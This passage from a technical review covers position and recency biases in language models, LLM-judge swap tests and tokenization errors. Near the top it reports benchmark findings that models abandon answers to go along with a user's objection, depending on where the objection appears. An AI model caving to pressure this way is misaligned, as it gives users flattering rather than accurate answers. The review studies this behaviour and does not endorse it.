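| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 76% | 85% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 63% | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.0-8B, base | 34% | 36% | 2.6 |

Both base models show the effect, so it does not require post-training as an assistant. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models more sensitive to where the claim appears, but only the Llama 3.0 pair supports this. In the Llama 3.1 pair, the base model was slightly more sensitive.

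It is also unclear how far the claim moved. According to the main text, it moved from the start of the prompt to the end, but in the appendix the question comes first in both versions and only the claim and the credentials trade places. If the appendix is right, the swap also changed whether the claim clearly came from the expert, since a claim placed before the credentials has no obvious speaker yet.

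To see which words drove the answers, Nguyen and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from a blank baseline to the full text and adds up how much each token raises the score of the chosen answer. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt, the expert's text received a larger share of the credit, relative to the question, when the model deferred than when it resisted. Within the expert's text, the claim received more of the credit and the credentials less when four of the five models deferred. But the claim contains the letter of the wrong answer, so a model that merely copied a recent letter would produce much the same pattern as one that trusted the expert.

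In longer conversations, simply comparing early and late claims can mislead. The SycEval benchmark scripts a user's objection and counts how often models go along with it. It reported that models did so more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two weaker of SycEval's four levels of pressure, only the early objection named an alternative answer. They added a late objection that also named one. Across five tests, models adopted an answer 14 to 49 points more often when the objection named it. When both the early and late objections named an answer, three tests reversed the published result, and models went along with the objection 14 to 33 points more often when it came after their own answer.

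The late version also adds the model's own earlier answer to the prompt, so this isn't a pure recency effect. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, giving in to the early objection 20.2 points more often than to the late one.

Gupta and colleagues also moved a formatting instruction unrelated to the dispute. Putting it in the original question instead of the objection raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. The instruction's wording differed slightly between the two positions. In a free-form test with fixed wording, the move lowered caving by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and made no difference in Qwen3-4B. A general preference for the latest text would not explain shifts in opposite directions. Because the effect varies by model, a correction for order that works for one model could make another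 worse.

### Built-in recency

The calculation for untrained networks produced a spike only at the last token, but many designs add a broader preference for recent text. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which some layers can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens. Before training, such a layer roughly averages its window. With a window of 64 tokens, two neighboring positions share 63 of the 64 terms in their averages, while positions more than a window apart share none. Nearby positions therefore have similar vectors, and later layers can use this similarity to favor recent tokens. Dawes and colleagues found this pattern in networks with random weights, and it grew stronger during training.

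They also point out that most of the common ways of encoding the distance between tokens favor recent ones, which suits the statistics of ordinary text. The preference is structural in these models, because a different encoding would remove it. But designers kept these encodings partly because they suit the data, and training could have taught the same preference.

In trained transformers, recency bias increases with depth. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each word in a ten-word window contributed to the next prediction. In four models, the last two words accounted for 30 to 40% of the total contribution in early layers and nearly all of it in the last layer. Shuffling the words hardly changed the pattern, which Rahimi and colleagues take as evidence that it belongs to the model rather than the text.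 This inference is reasonable, but a habit learned in training would also persist after shuffling, because it is stored in the model's weights. The concentration in the last layer is almost automatic, since the model computes its prediction from the last position.

### Recurrent and state-space models

State-space models, an alternative to transformers, have a more direct structural reason for recency. They read tokens one at a time and keep a running summary h, which they update at each step:

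h_t = A_t × h_(t−1) + new input

In most current versions, the entries of A_t lie between 0 and 1, so each step shrinks what the summary already holds. If A_t is always 0.99, 37% of a token's contribution remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a token's influence through one such layer falls at least exponentially with distance. It also measures this decline in Mamba, a widely used state-space model, before and during training.

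They also trained several kinds of model to classify images flattened into sequences of 1,024 pixels. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while adding it to the first 32 cut accuracy only to 65.8%. Noise at the start hurt a transformer trained on the same images more, cutting its accuracy from 58.0% to 44.7%, compared with 53.5% for noise at the end. Habits from written text cannot explain Mamba's recency bias here, because the training data contained no text.

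However, a trained language model can favor early tokens even when its architecture has built-in decay. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) gave four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models sequences of random tokens in which one token kept returning. The prompt ended with that token, and they measured the probability each model assigned to the tokens that had followed it earlier. Mistral's transformer favored tokens that followed late appearances, while Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, favored those that followed early ones. Overall, the results showed no consistent difference between the two families. These results are consistent with the proof, because training sets the decay rates and a rate very close to 1 preserves early tokens for a long time. The seven models also differed in size and training data, which could have hidden an effect of architecture.

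### Recency as a learned habit

Salvatore and colleagues' list experiments showed that training alone can create recency, and ordinary language models show signs of this too. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) tested memory for lists in Pythia, a family of open models, and found no recency in the smallest one. Primacy was stable across models, but recency differed between two versions of the family, apparently because of details of their training.

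A model would plausibly learn to favor the latest statement because users sometimes correct themselves. If someone writes "Book the nine o'clock train" and then "Actually, make it ten", the model should follow the second message. The same habit is a mistake in the mountain bet, where the order of the claims is irrelevant. However, Wu and colleagues note that nobody knows how the importance of information varies with position in natural text, so it is unclear how much recency bias a model should pick up from it.

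Chat training makes the two influences in the bets especially hard to separate. The last message before an assistant's reply is usually the user's, so examples that train a model to follow the latest message also train it to follow the user. A developer could test this by training matched models on conversations that differ only in whether the user's opinion comes before or after a long document. If recency bias is partly a learned habit, the models trained with the opinion last should rely more on whatever comes last, even in a bet between two strangers.

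## Position bias in models that judge answers

Developers often use one language model to grade others. In pairwise judging, an LLM judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Its verdicts help rank models and choose their training examples, so a preference for whichever answer comes first can distort both the rankings and the training data.

The effect of order is also easier to isolate in judging than in the bets. The two answers usually come from unnamed systems and the user has expressed no opinion, so a preference for one position can't be flattery.

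### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two answers twice, once in each order. The verdict is stable if the same answer wins both times. If the same slot (the first or second place in the prompt) wins both times, the verdict has changed with the order. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. The same answer wins both times on 60 pairs, the first slot wins twice on 28, and the second slot wins twice on 12. The flip rate is (28 + 12)/100 = 40%.

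The net lean measures how far the verdicts favor one slot overall:

net lean = |P(first) − 0.5|

P(first) is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot. Each stable pair contributes one such verdict, because the winning answer comes first in only one of the two orders. Each of the 28 pairs contributes two. P(first) is therefore (60 + 56)/200 = 0.58, and the net lean is 0.08. If the 40 flips had split 20 and 20, the lean would be zero, but the order would still change the verdict on 40 of the 100 pairs.

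Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, separate quality from position with two numbers. θ is the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and β is its preference for the first slot. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins:

A shown first: 2θ + 2β

A shown second: 2θ − 2β

If A wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so θ is 0.65 and β is 0.45. Without the position effect, A would win 79% of the time. Given two equally good answers, this judge would pick the first one 71% of the time. Testing only one order gives only the sum of θ and β, so a good answer in a neutral slot can look the same as a mediocre answer in a favored one.

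A judge that always gives its more probable verdict will flip only when β is larger than θ in absolute value. If β were the same for every pair, the judge would favor the same slot in every flip. Most real judges flip in both directions, so a fixed preference for one slot rarely explains all of their flips.

### How much judges lean

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the net lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions, with the models' randomness set to zero. The lean ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model that gave one slot about 69% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper counterpart to Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a lean of 0.125. But smaller models weren't always worse. GPT-5.4-mini had a lean of only 0.013, compared with 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

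Qwen 3 8B also had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that repeated runs always agree. A developer who checked only whether the judge repeated its verdicts would have missed the bias.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, also recorded the direction of the flips. Four models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. In the first drafts, the longer summary had won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, so Zarei and colleagues held all summaries to about the same length. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders, with the article either before or after the two summaries, and had to pick a winner:

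| Judge and layout | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53% | 0.256 (first) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% | 33% | 0.092 (second) |
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28% | 0.033 (second) |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% | 46% | 0.128 (second) |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27% | 0.019 (first) |
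| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% | 49% | 0.159 (second) |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25% | 0.067 (first) |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% | 24% | 0.005 (second) |

Flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. A model with a lean of nearly zero can still flip often, as GPT-OSS-120b (last row) did on almost a quarter of the pairs.

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favored the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the second summary in both orders on only 1% of pairs, whereas ordinary recency bias would favor that summary because it is closest to the end of the prompt.

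Zhang and colleagues tested three models on SummEval, an older collection of summaries with human ratings, and found a much more one-sided judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot twice on 794 pairs and the first slot twice on only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned toward the second slot, by 273 pairs to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to even, at 68 to 38. But Norman and colleagues measured a lean of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench, so the model does not show the same extreme preference on every dataset.

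The direction of GPT-4o-mini's bias also varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had the model compare two strong answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and reports that the first answer won the majority on 21 of them. The sample is small, and it is not entirely clear from the description whether wins were counted by slot or by answer. The summary experiment gives clearer evidence that the direction can reverse. When Zarei and colleagues reworded the prompt to allow a tie, with the summaries before the article, the first slot's share of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts rose from 37.2% to 59.5%. The model declared a tie only 0.5% of the time, so the change came almost entirely from the new wording.

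Position bias also varies with the criterion and the language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) averaged results over several judges and found a lean toward the first slot for every criterion and every language. In English, the judges picked the first slot twice on 18.9% of pairs and the second slot twice on 2.2%. In Urdu, the figures were 11.5% and 2.2%. Among the criteria, the lean was strongest for relevance (17.9% against 2.9%) and weakest for naturalness (13.2% against 8.6%).

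Some recent judges pass the test. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), none of the language models from 2026 had a position bias, but one did appear in all eight "typed decision models", a cheaper alternative for making such choices. A clean result on one task may not carry over to another, however. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lean of just 0.004 on MT-Bench, but in *Tampered ML* (2026) it had one of the most visible position biases when choosing between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw.

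### Chance, wording and letters

Some judges change their verdict when given exactly the same prompt again, so a flip does not always mean that the judge prefers a slot. To measure this, Zarei and colleagues repeated part of their experiment three times without changing anything. When both runs in a pair named a winner, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their verdict 1.6% to 4.3% of the time. The two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, did so 11% to 15% of the time, so chance accounts for a larger part of their flips.

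Some judges change their verdicts when the answers are swapped, even without randomness. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models with randomness turned off. Judging the answers again in the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping them changed 19 to 47, depending on the model.

Even a perfectly repeatable verdict can change when the prompt changes slightly. In the summary experiment, adding the option of a tie changed the winner in 10 to 24% of the cases where the judge named one under both wordings. Swapping the answers also changes the prompt, so some flips may reflect a general sensitivity to small changes. Such flips would tend to be split between the two slots, as GPT-OSS-120b's were when the summaries came first.

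*Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows why random error around a stable preference can't explain a flip rate above 50%. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability p each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If it ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability q, it flips with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. For Gemma, an open model from Google, the estimate of q was about 0.88, which corresponds to a flip rate of 79%. A flip rate below 50% could come from random error or from a milder position bias in a judge that also responds to the answers themselves.

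Another way to isolate the effect of position is to remove the difference in quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) shows the judge two identical answers, so any preference must come from the position or the label.

Most judging prompts call the first answer "A" and the second "B", and these labels stay in place when the answers are swapped, so a judge that tends to output the letter "A" will look like one that favors the first position. Separating the two biases requires also swapping the labels, so that the first answer is called "B". The biases could also have different causes, since a preference for a letter might come from how often it was the correct option in training data.

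The two layouts in the summary experiment partly test whether the bias comes from a preference for a letter. The first summary was always labeled "A", but DeepSeek-V3.1 favored "A" when the article came first and "B" when it came last. A fixed preference for a letter cannot produce that reversal, though it could still contribute to how strongly the model favored one summary over the other.

The same problem arises when a judge picks a score from a list of descriptions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffled the list to vary the position of each score. Some judges favored the first option and others the last. When judges scored several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

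A judge can pass the swap test and still be inaccurate. On JudgeBench, which contains harder questions with objectively right or wrong answers, Shaik and colleagues found that judges were correct on only 60 to 69% of the pairs where their verdicts were stable. Removing position bias can also lower accuracy if another bias is stronger. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on comparisons where the worse answer looks better on the surface. Averaging over the two answer orders reduced the judges' agreement with human labels from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had been partly masking a preference for longer answers. On the other seven benchmarks, averaging improved agreement.

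### Close answers and ties

The log-odds formula predicts that order matters most when the answers are close in quality. The judge with a β of 0.45 picks the first of two equal answers 71% of the time. But if one answer is good enough to win 99% of the time without a position effect, it still wins 97.6% of the time in the less favorable slot. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also reports that position bias is greatest when the quality gap is small.

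Position bias depends on how large a difference in quality the judge can detect between the answers. Norman and colleagues measured median flip rates of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench across 16 judges. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, probably because they could usually tell which answer was correct. Both agreed with JudgeBench's labels more than 95% of the time.

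Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge falls back on position when it has to pick a winner but can't tell the answers apart. Their summaries were all of similar length and covered the same articles, so they often differed little in quality. Yet the pairs that produced flips were barely more alike than the stable ones, with average text similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868. Similar wording doesn't always mean similar quality, so these scores neither confirm nor rule out the idea.

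*Tampered ML* shows that a fallback cannot explain every flip. It examined cases where a judge picked the sound research design in one order and the flawed one in the other. If the judge had been guessing, its explanation for the correct choice should often have missed the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted flaw in 92% of these explanations, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. The judges could find the flaw, but the order affected whether they did or how much weight they gave it. *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation judges, also found that difficulty and position were partly separate, since order sensitivity could not fully explain the lower agreement with humans on hard cases.

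Allowing ties seems an obvious remedy when answers are close. Forcing a choice also hides information, as Zhang and colleagues prove. If a judge picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, the same result could come from comparisons with no ties, or from comparisons where half are ties, A is better in 30%, and B is better in 20%.

A tie option can replace one inconsistency with another. When the article came first, the option reduced GPT-5-mini's flip rate from 27.1% to 12.8%. But on another 26.4% of pairs, the model declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so its verdicts disagreed more often overall. Total disagreement rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet with the article first, its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the prompt allowed ties.

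The tie option worked better when judges first wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared the pair on four separate criteria. For GPT-4o-mini, with the summaries first, disagreement on these criteria fell from 82.2% to 61.1% with the tie option alone, to 63.2% with the written analysis alone, and to 36.4% with both. The combined reduction was slightly larger than the sum of the two separate reductions. However, the same summary won in both orders in only 8.9% of these comparisons, because most of the consistent verdicts were ties.

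*mimeo* (2026) points out that when a judge can declare ties, 50% is no longer the right benchmark for chance consistency, because chance consistency depends on how often the judge uses each verdict. A judge that always declared a tie, for example, would be perfectly consistent but useless. Ties also affect the net lean. If a judge picks each slot 40% of the time and declares a tie the other 20%, P(first) is 0.4, which looks like a lean of 0.1 unless the calculation excludes ties.

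### What reasoning changes

Judges that reason step by step before giving a verdict are usually more consistent. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with their thinking mode on and off. Average consistency was 83–91% with thinking off and 91–94% with it on, across a set of bias tests that included the swap test but excluded a test of answer length. *JudgeLRM* (2025) describes a judge trained to reason that was more consistent than the model it started from and less biased toward the first answer, but about as biased toward the second.

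In the log-odds formula, reasoning probably increases θ more than it reduces β. A judge that checks the answers in detail finds more reasons to prefer one of them, so fewer pairs are close enough for position to matter. The written reasoning also puts the relevant points near the end of the text, where the judge can use them for its final verdict without going back through two long answers.

But the model writes its reasoning after reading the answers in a particular order, so position can affect the reasoning too. *Tampered ML* looked at pairs that each model judged correctly in both orders. Several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when the original design came second.

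The written analyses in the summary experiment avoided this problem because the judges analyzed each summary separately and named no winner. Zarei and colleagues reused the same analyses in both orders. When the judges picked a winner on each criterion, their choices still flipped with the order in 27 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the layout. The analyses did not remove the bias, because the final comparison still presented the summaries in some order.

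More reasoning may also make a judge less likely to declare a tie. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b declared ties in 12.7% of its verdicts at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.3% at its highest, though Zarei and colleagues ran each setting only once. The 21-judge comparison doesn't show the effect of reasoning, because Norman and colleagues switched it off in seven models to keep the test uniform.

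### Where the lean comes from

The causal mask alone doesn't determine the size or direction of a judge's position bias. Nearly all current judges are transformers with this mask, which gives early tokens more influence before training. If nothing else affected the bias, they should all lean toward the first slot. But Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned almost entirely toward the second slot on SummEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no lean on MT-Bench, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed direction with the layout.

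The mask may still contribute. It could push every judge toward the first slot while other influences push some of them harder the other way. Differences between models don't have to come from training, because the models also differ in depth, positional encodings and how strongly their layers mix positions, all of which can shift influence between the start and end of a prompt. Developers of commercial models rarely publish these details.

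Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem because its architecture and training stay fixed. In these comparisons, layout and wording both affect position bias, and the results by language and criterion suggest that the task does too. The effect of layout is structural in the sense that layout is part of the input format. But training may have determined how the model responds to each layout, and the swap test can't show whether it did.

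Researchers have located part of the bias inside the network. Mukherjee and Sitaram worked with 41 open judges and disabled the attention heads that contributed most to position bias. This reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the same heads contribute to it across tasks. Locating these heads does not show whether the bias comes from architecture or training, because the architecture determines which positions a head can draw on and training determines how much weight it gives them.

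Shaik and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict whether swapping the order of two answers would flip a judge's verdict. It did so from the judge's internal state just before the first verdict, without seeing the swapped version. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, it ranked them correctly 62 to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A classifier trained on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench. The judge's internal state therefore contains information about how sensitive a verdict is to order, but Shaik and colleagues did not test whether the judge uses it.

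The best evidence for a learned component comes from JudgeLRM, where further training made an existing model less biased toward the first answer. But the training also taught the model to reason at length, and the extra text may have reduced the bias without changing the underlying preference for a position. *Flex-Judge* (2025) suggests that judges learn the preference from training data in which the correct answer is usually at the beginning or end of the prompt, but it cites earlier work for this and does not test it. Its own judges favored the first answer more than human raters did.

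The origin of the bias remains unsettled. None of these studies runs the swap test on both a base model and its post-trained version, which would show whether the bias appears before assistant training, and none trains matched judges on comparisons that differ only in where the better answer appears. Yu and colleagues' retrievers worked best near the position their fine-tuning data had favored. If judges behaved the same way, training with the better answer always second should produce a bias toward the second answer, and any bias that remained after balanced training would have to come from the architecture, the prompt format or earlier training.

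## Errors caused by tokenization, and errors wrongly blamed on it

Researchers have trained matched models to measure what a tokenizer does, though nobody has trained matched judges to find the source of their position bias. Tokenization is a popular explanation for models' odd mistakes, especially miscounting the letters in a word. It does cause some errors, but in other cases the explanation has failed when researchers tested it.

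### How a tokenizer splits text

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single bytes (a plain English letter is one byte). It finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several.

Where the cuts fall depends on the sample and the vocabulary size. GPT-2's tokenizer has about 50,000 entries and Gemma 2's has about 256,000. Altıntaş and colleagues show how each splits the chemical term "tetraoxide":

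| Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tet + ra + oxide |
| Gemma 2 | tetra + oxide |

Both networks receive "oxide" as a single number, which doesn't indicate that the word contains an x. A model can learn this only from training text that connects the token to its letters, such as a spelling lesson. A typo can also change where a word is split, so that one wrong letter gives the model different tokens.

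Numbers raise a similar problem. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts digits into groups of up to three from the left, so 1337 becomes "133" and "7". The last digit has its own token in 1337 but shares one in 337, so a model must learn several ways to add the same digits. The Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 tokenizers avoid this by giving each digit its own token, so long numbers take up more of the prompt.

### Glitch tokens

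A tokenizer's vocabulary can contain tokens that almost never appear in a model's training data. Developers often reuse a tokenizer built from a different sample of text, and a string that was common enough in that sample to get its own token may be very rare in the new model's data. Training then rarely adjusts the token's embedding, which may stay close to its random starting values.

BPE also leaves intermediate pieces in the vocabulary. Qwen3.8's tokenizer builds "rastructure" as a step toward "Infrastructure". Whenever the full word appears, the longer token replaces the piece, so the network probably receives "rastructure" as a separate token very rarely.

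A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model's output inconsistent with its input. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". When asked about this string, a model described a game about building forts. When the prompt had a space between "fort" and "awesome", the model gave the relevant answer and described a library of icons.

Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models. Each model had to repeat the entry, spell it and count its characters, and an entry that failed any of these tests counted as a glitch. The share of glitches ranged from 12% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral-7B. This definition is broad, and 15 to 29% of the flagged entries failed only the character count. Tang and colleagues also did not measure how often each entry appeared in training, so some of the flagged entries may have appeared often.

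### Repairing a token without changing the model

Deleting the merges that create glitch tokens, so that the network receives their parts instead, increased the total number of failures in Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and there are many more normal tokens than glitch tokens. Without "rastructure", for instance, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure" and split it into three pieces, which the model handled badly.

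For each glitch token, GlitchPatch looks for other sequences of vocabulary entries that produce exactly the same bytes, using only entries that passed all three tests. It tries up to eight candidates in complete prompts and saves the best one if it also passes a separate check. When the glitch token later appears in a prompt, software replaces its number with the numbers of the saved pieces. The tokenizer, the text and the network's weights all stay the same.

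This fixed an average of 85.1% of the glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0% across models. It had no effect on normal tokens, because the software replaces only tokens on its list. On tasks outside the three tests, such as answering questions about a string or copying it exactly, average accuracy in five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

GlitchPatch changed only the split, so the original split must have contributed to the errors it fixed, and those errors are at least partly structural. But changing what the network has learned can also fix glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with two methods that keep the original split. GlitchEdit, which rewrites the embeddings of the affected tokens, fixed 58% of the glitch tokens, and GlitchCleaner, which trains a small addition to the network, fixed 71%.

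Many glitches therefore seem to come from tokenization and training together. The tokenizer creates an entry, training fails to produce a usable embedding for it, and correcting either problem can be enough to fix the glitch. GlitchPatch cannot test this for every token. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens cannot be split another way, mostly because they are already single bytes or very short.

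The choice of pieces also mattered. Splitting glitch tokens into single characters or bytes, with no limit on length, fixed only 48 to 54% of them in the three models tested, while GlitchPatch's choices fixed 85 to 89%. If the only problem were that tokens hide their letters, showing every letter should have worked best. These models apparently work better with familiar chunks than with long runs of single letters.

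### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Glitch tokens make up a small part of ordinary text. *TokSuite* measures the wider effect of tokenization with fourteen matched models. Each has about one billion parameters and uses a tokenizer from an existing model. Altıntaş and colleagues trained them all for 100,000 steps on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text.

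To match the models' starting values despite their different vocabularies, Altıntaş and colleagues combined the fourteen vocabularies into one master list and assigned a starting embedding to each string on it. If two tokenizers both had an entry for "oxide", that entry began with the same vector in both models.

The test consisted of easy multiple-choice completions, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers then altered the questions in ways that real users might, producing about 5,000 items in total. The score is the relative loss in accuracy:

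loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a loss of 20%. The table shows the average loss, the range across the fourteen models, and the loss for the model that used ByT5's tokenizer, which treats every byte as a separate token:

| Change to the question | Average | Range | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 11% | 4–18% | 4% |
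| Typos, scanning errors and odd spacing, English | 15% | 10–19% | 14% |
| The same, other languages | 21% | 18–25% | 18% |
| Mathematical formatting | 22% | 14–29% | 17% |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | 28% | 10–43% | 29% |
| Changes to accents and other marks, other languages | 44% | 33–55% | 44% |
| Styled characters, such as circled letters | 53% | 11–61% | 53% |

Across all categories, the average loss ranged from 17% to 27% depending on the tokenizer. Two more runs with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer and different random starting values gave similar results, so chance is unlikely to explain a range this wide, though chance could explain the order of the many models that scored between 24% and 27%.

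The ByT5 column helps separate the effect of broken words from the effect of unusual text. A typo changes only a few of ByT5's tokens and cannot turn a familiar word into unfamiliar chunks. If chunking caused most of the damage, ByT5 should have lost much less than the other models. It did lose much less on English spelling errors, but its overall loss was 22%, close to the average of 24%. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from the text itself, because altered questions look less like the training data however they are tokenized.

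The tokenizer has its clearest effect on styled characters. Thirteen models lost between 51% and 61%, while the model with XGLM's tokenizer lost 11%. XGLM's tokenizer converts styled characters to plain ones before splitting the text, so the model never has to recognize them, but it also cannot write them.

The model with TokenMonster's tokenizer, which has only 32,000 entries and was built from English text alone, had the lowest overall loss, 17%. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it helps to give a word the same tokens regardless of capital letters and spacing. But this model also had less accuracy to lose, since it answered 88% of the unaltered English questions correctly, against 98% for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

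The same problem affects a repair they tried on the Gemma 2 version. Converting the model's token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes cut the average loss from 26% to 17%, but it also lowered accuracy on the unaltered questions from 86% to 65%.

### Equal tokens and unequal text

Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed because a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. The ByT5 version trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, the version with a tokenizer called Comma on 278, and the Gemma 2 version on 471. Some of the differences between tokenizers could therefore come from the amount of training text.

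To check this, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models, all on the same text. The average loss was again about 24%, and they conclude that the amount of text does not explain the differences in robustness. But the range of losses narrowed from 22–26% with equal tokens to 23–25% with equal text, and Comma lost its lead. The check left out TokenMonster, which had the lowest loss, and ByT5, which was trained on the least text.

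Models with different tokenizers also take different numbers of training steps to cover the same text. The Comma model took 62% more steps than the Llama 3.2 model to get through the same documents, so a researcher can match the text or the number of steps, but not both. The fourteen tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, splitting method and treatment of spaces all at once, so the results rarely show which feature made the difference.

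Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama 3.2 version at three sizes. The overall loss was 26% with 300 million parameters, 26% with one billion and 22% with seven billion, which they take as evidence that the tokenizer matters more than size. But the loss from English typos and similar noise fell from 20% to 15% to 9% as the model grew, while the loss from styled characters stayed between 57% and 60%. A larger model can evidently learn to cope with typos with the same tokenizer. For styled characters, changing the tokenizer helped far more than making the model larger.

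### Edits that change only the tokens

A word can have several valid splits into tokens, and a model may write any of them. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, argue that this misleads models when they edit text. They bracketed about 5% of the content words in news articles and asked models to replace those words and leave everything else alone. They ran over 11,000 trials on open models (ten by their count, though they list eleven).

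In some trials the word stayed the same but its tokens changed. For "unbelievable", a model might replace the single token with "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call these "phantom edits" and sort them into eight types, including split acronyms ("HIV" as "H" and "IV") and split plurals. They argue that the model treats the new tokens as a new word, so it completes the task at the token level.

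Most phantom edits were simpler. In Gemma3-4B, 72% of them swapped one token for another. Many vocabularies contain two versions of a common word, one with a space in front and one without, and Ayoobi and colleagues attribute most of the swaps to these pairs.

The brackets could be a more ordinary cause of these swaps. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, while the same word in running text usually has one. If a model copied the word instead of replacing it, and also added or dropped a bracket, it could produce the swap without treating the two tokens as different words.

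Ayoobi and colleagues then prevented the models from writing the tokens involved in phantom edits. The share of phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5%, and most models also left fewer words completely unchanged. They conclude that the models had been able to find replacements all along. However, blocking a word's tokens pushes a model toward a different word whether the model had confused the tokens or simply copied the word. Marking the words without changing the spaces around them, for example with a numbered list of words to replace, would better distinguish the two errors.

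### Can a model count letters it doesn't see?

The popular explanation for miscounted letters is that the model sees tokens and not letters. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, shows why this is incomplete. The number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens. For the letter t in "tetraoxide", the two tokenizers give:

GPT-2: 2 (tet) + 0 (ra) + 0 (oxide) = 2

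Gemma 2: 2 (tetra) + 0 (oxide) = 2

A vocabulary is finite, so a network could in principle store the number of t's in every token and add up the numbers for the tokens in its input. Splitting text into tokens loses no information that the task requires, but the network has to learn in training what each token contains and how to add reliably.

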